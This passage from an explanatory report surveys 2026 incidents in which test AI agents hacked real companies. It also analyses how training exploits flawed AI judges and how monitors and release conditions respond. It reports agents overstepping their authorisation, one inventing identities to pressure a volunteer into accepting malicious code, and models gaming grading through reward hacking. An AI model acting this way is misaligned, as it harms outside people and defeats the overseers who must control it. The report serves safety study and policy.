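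Anthropic first described these as mainly operational failures in which Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. In its revised assessment, it blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, because the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercises.

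UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Misleading instructions had made some agents think the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

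Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reports that Google later confirmed a similar case.

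These models were dangerous while they were still easy to fool. During the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, so it lost its last reason to stop and continued. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, had made much the same mistake when it believed forged board minutes, but in that case gullibility made the agent worse at its job.

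Resistance to strangers doesn't guarantee restraint either. In the prompt-injection benchmark described earlier, Mythos 5 was much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions at UK AISI, over 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, over 35 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in its own tests and UK AISI's were intentionally running without cyber safeguards. The incidents therefore rule out any claim that these models cannot break into real systems, but they are weak evidence about the protected versions the public uses. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Both companies ran these checks afterwards,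 on attacks they already knew about.

OpenAI gave outside investigators limited access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of its incidents.

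In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the 30% rate is poor evidence of what the models would do outside a test, and a safety case couldn't rely on it.

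### When one model judges another

Developers can't have people check every answer a model gives during training, so they often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then reward the main model for answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by FAR.AI, argues that these scoring models, like other AI systems, have exploitable flaws and that training will find them. A bad answer that exploits such a flaw to score highly earns as much reward as a good one. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore act as the adversary without anyone planning an attack.

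The mathematics shows how a rare flaw can take over. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ the judge's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. The best solution has a simple form:

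$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's answers contains a trick that the judge wrongly scores at 10, and the rest correctly get 8, so the judge is right 99.9% of the time. The best solution uses the trick in 0.7% of answers with $\beta = 1$ and in 96% with $\beta = 0.2$. Training has shifted the answers toward the kind that the same judge gets wrong, much as an opponent can make KataGo face a ring in every game. A strong penalty prevents this, but it would equally hold back a rare answer that deserved a 10.

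FAR.AI rated several training and checking methods by how able the main model would be to exploit its AI helper and how much incentive it would have:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a judge trained on human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted supervision, such as debates between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
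| Imitation, then improvement by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are opinions. Auditing looks safer because the tool's result doesn't directly train the model. But a company that has spent a lot of money on a model may respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and repeating the audit, which gives the model another chance to pass for the wrong reason.

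One reply is that the judge only needs to be right about the answers the model is currently giving. If people keep labelling new answers, they can correct the judge whenever the model starts to exploit it. A weak judge then requires more human labour but doesn't necessarily make the result unsafe. This works if people can recognise the exploits and keep pace with the training. In Go, KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack even after repeated repairs, so people might have to label a large number of answers.

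Developers can also drop the separate judge and train the main model directly on people's choices between answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. That removes one target, but people can be fooled too, and the method doesn't help with work that people can't assess without AI assistance.

OpenAI's incident is evidence against the further reply that a model which has learned to fool its judge will only be less useful, so the company will notice and fix it. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the hacking tests. However, the cheating exploited weaknesses in grading generally, which may not have included weaknesses in an AI judge.

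The evidence from 2026 on AI judges is mixed. When Anthropic ran new monitors on records of its incidents, those that examined the models' written reasoning caught every case except the Mythos 5 one, where that reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happened caught this kind of behaviour reliably. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation.

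These results don't settle whether stronger judges are harder to exploit, because the companies compared different kinds of monitor rather than weaker and stronger judges facing the same attack. In the results on jailbreaks and hijacked agents, resistance depended more on the developer's work than on general capability, which is a reason not to assume that stronger judges are harder to exploit. A safety case that relies on an AI judge should treat the model being judged as the attacker. The model's attack budget would include how much training it receives on the judge's scores and how many times the developer retrains it after a failed check.

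FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. It set a low standard for "solved", under which a system could permanently lose 10% in its trades and still pass, provided nobody could exploit it to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI was more hopeful about training methods that still work when the judge has flaws.

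### Robustness as a condition of release

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a more capable model needs better safeguards before its developer may release it. Robustness is therefore a separate condition from capability, and it is harder to meet when the model is more capable. Anthropic already followed this approach in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections for a new model. The US government applied a similar condition in June 2026, when it restricted access to Fable 5 until Anthropic had addressed a jailbreak.

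Anthropic has since gone further and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026). The filters matter because the models are so capable. If Anthropic had treated weak filters as a sign of limited intelligence, it would have had less reason to hold the models back.

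European law also separates the two. Owotogbe and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

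A condition on public release wouldn't have prevented the incidents of 2026, because they all happened during tests. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards "will not be enough". UK AISI's agents misbehaved for up to three days before its security team noticed.

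Developers have therefore begun to set conditions for training and testing too. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI requires that models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have their reasoning monitored whenever they are trained or tested with tools. It also paused some training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked.
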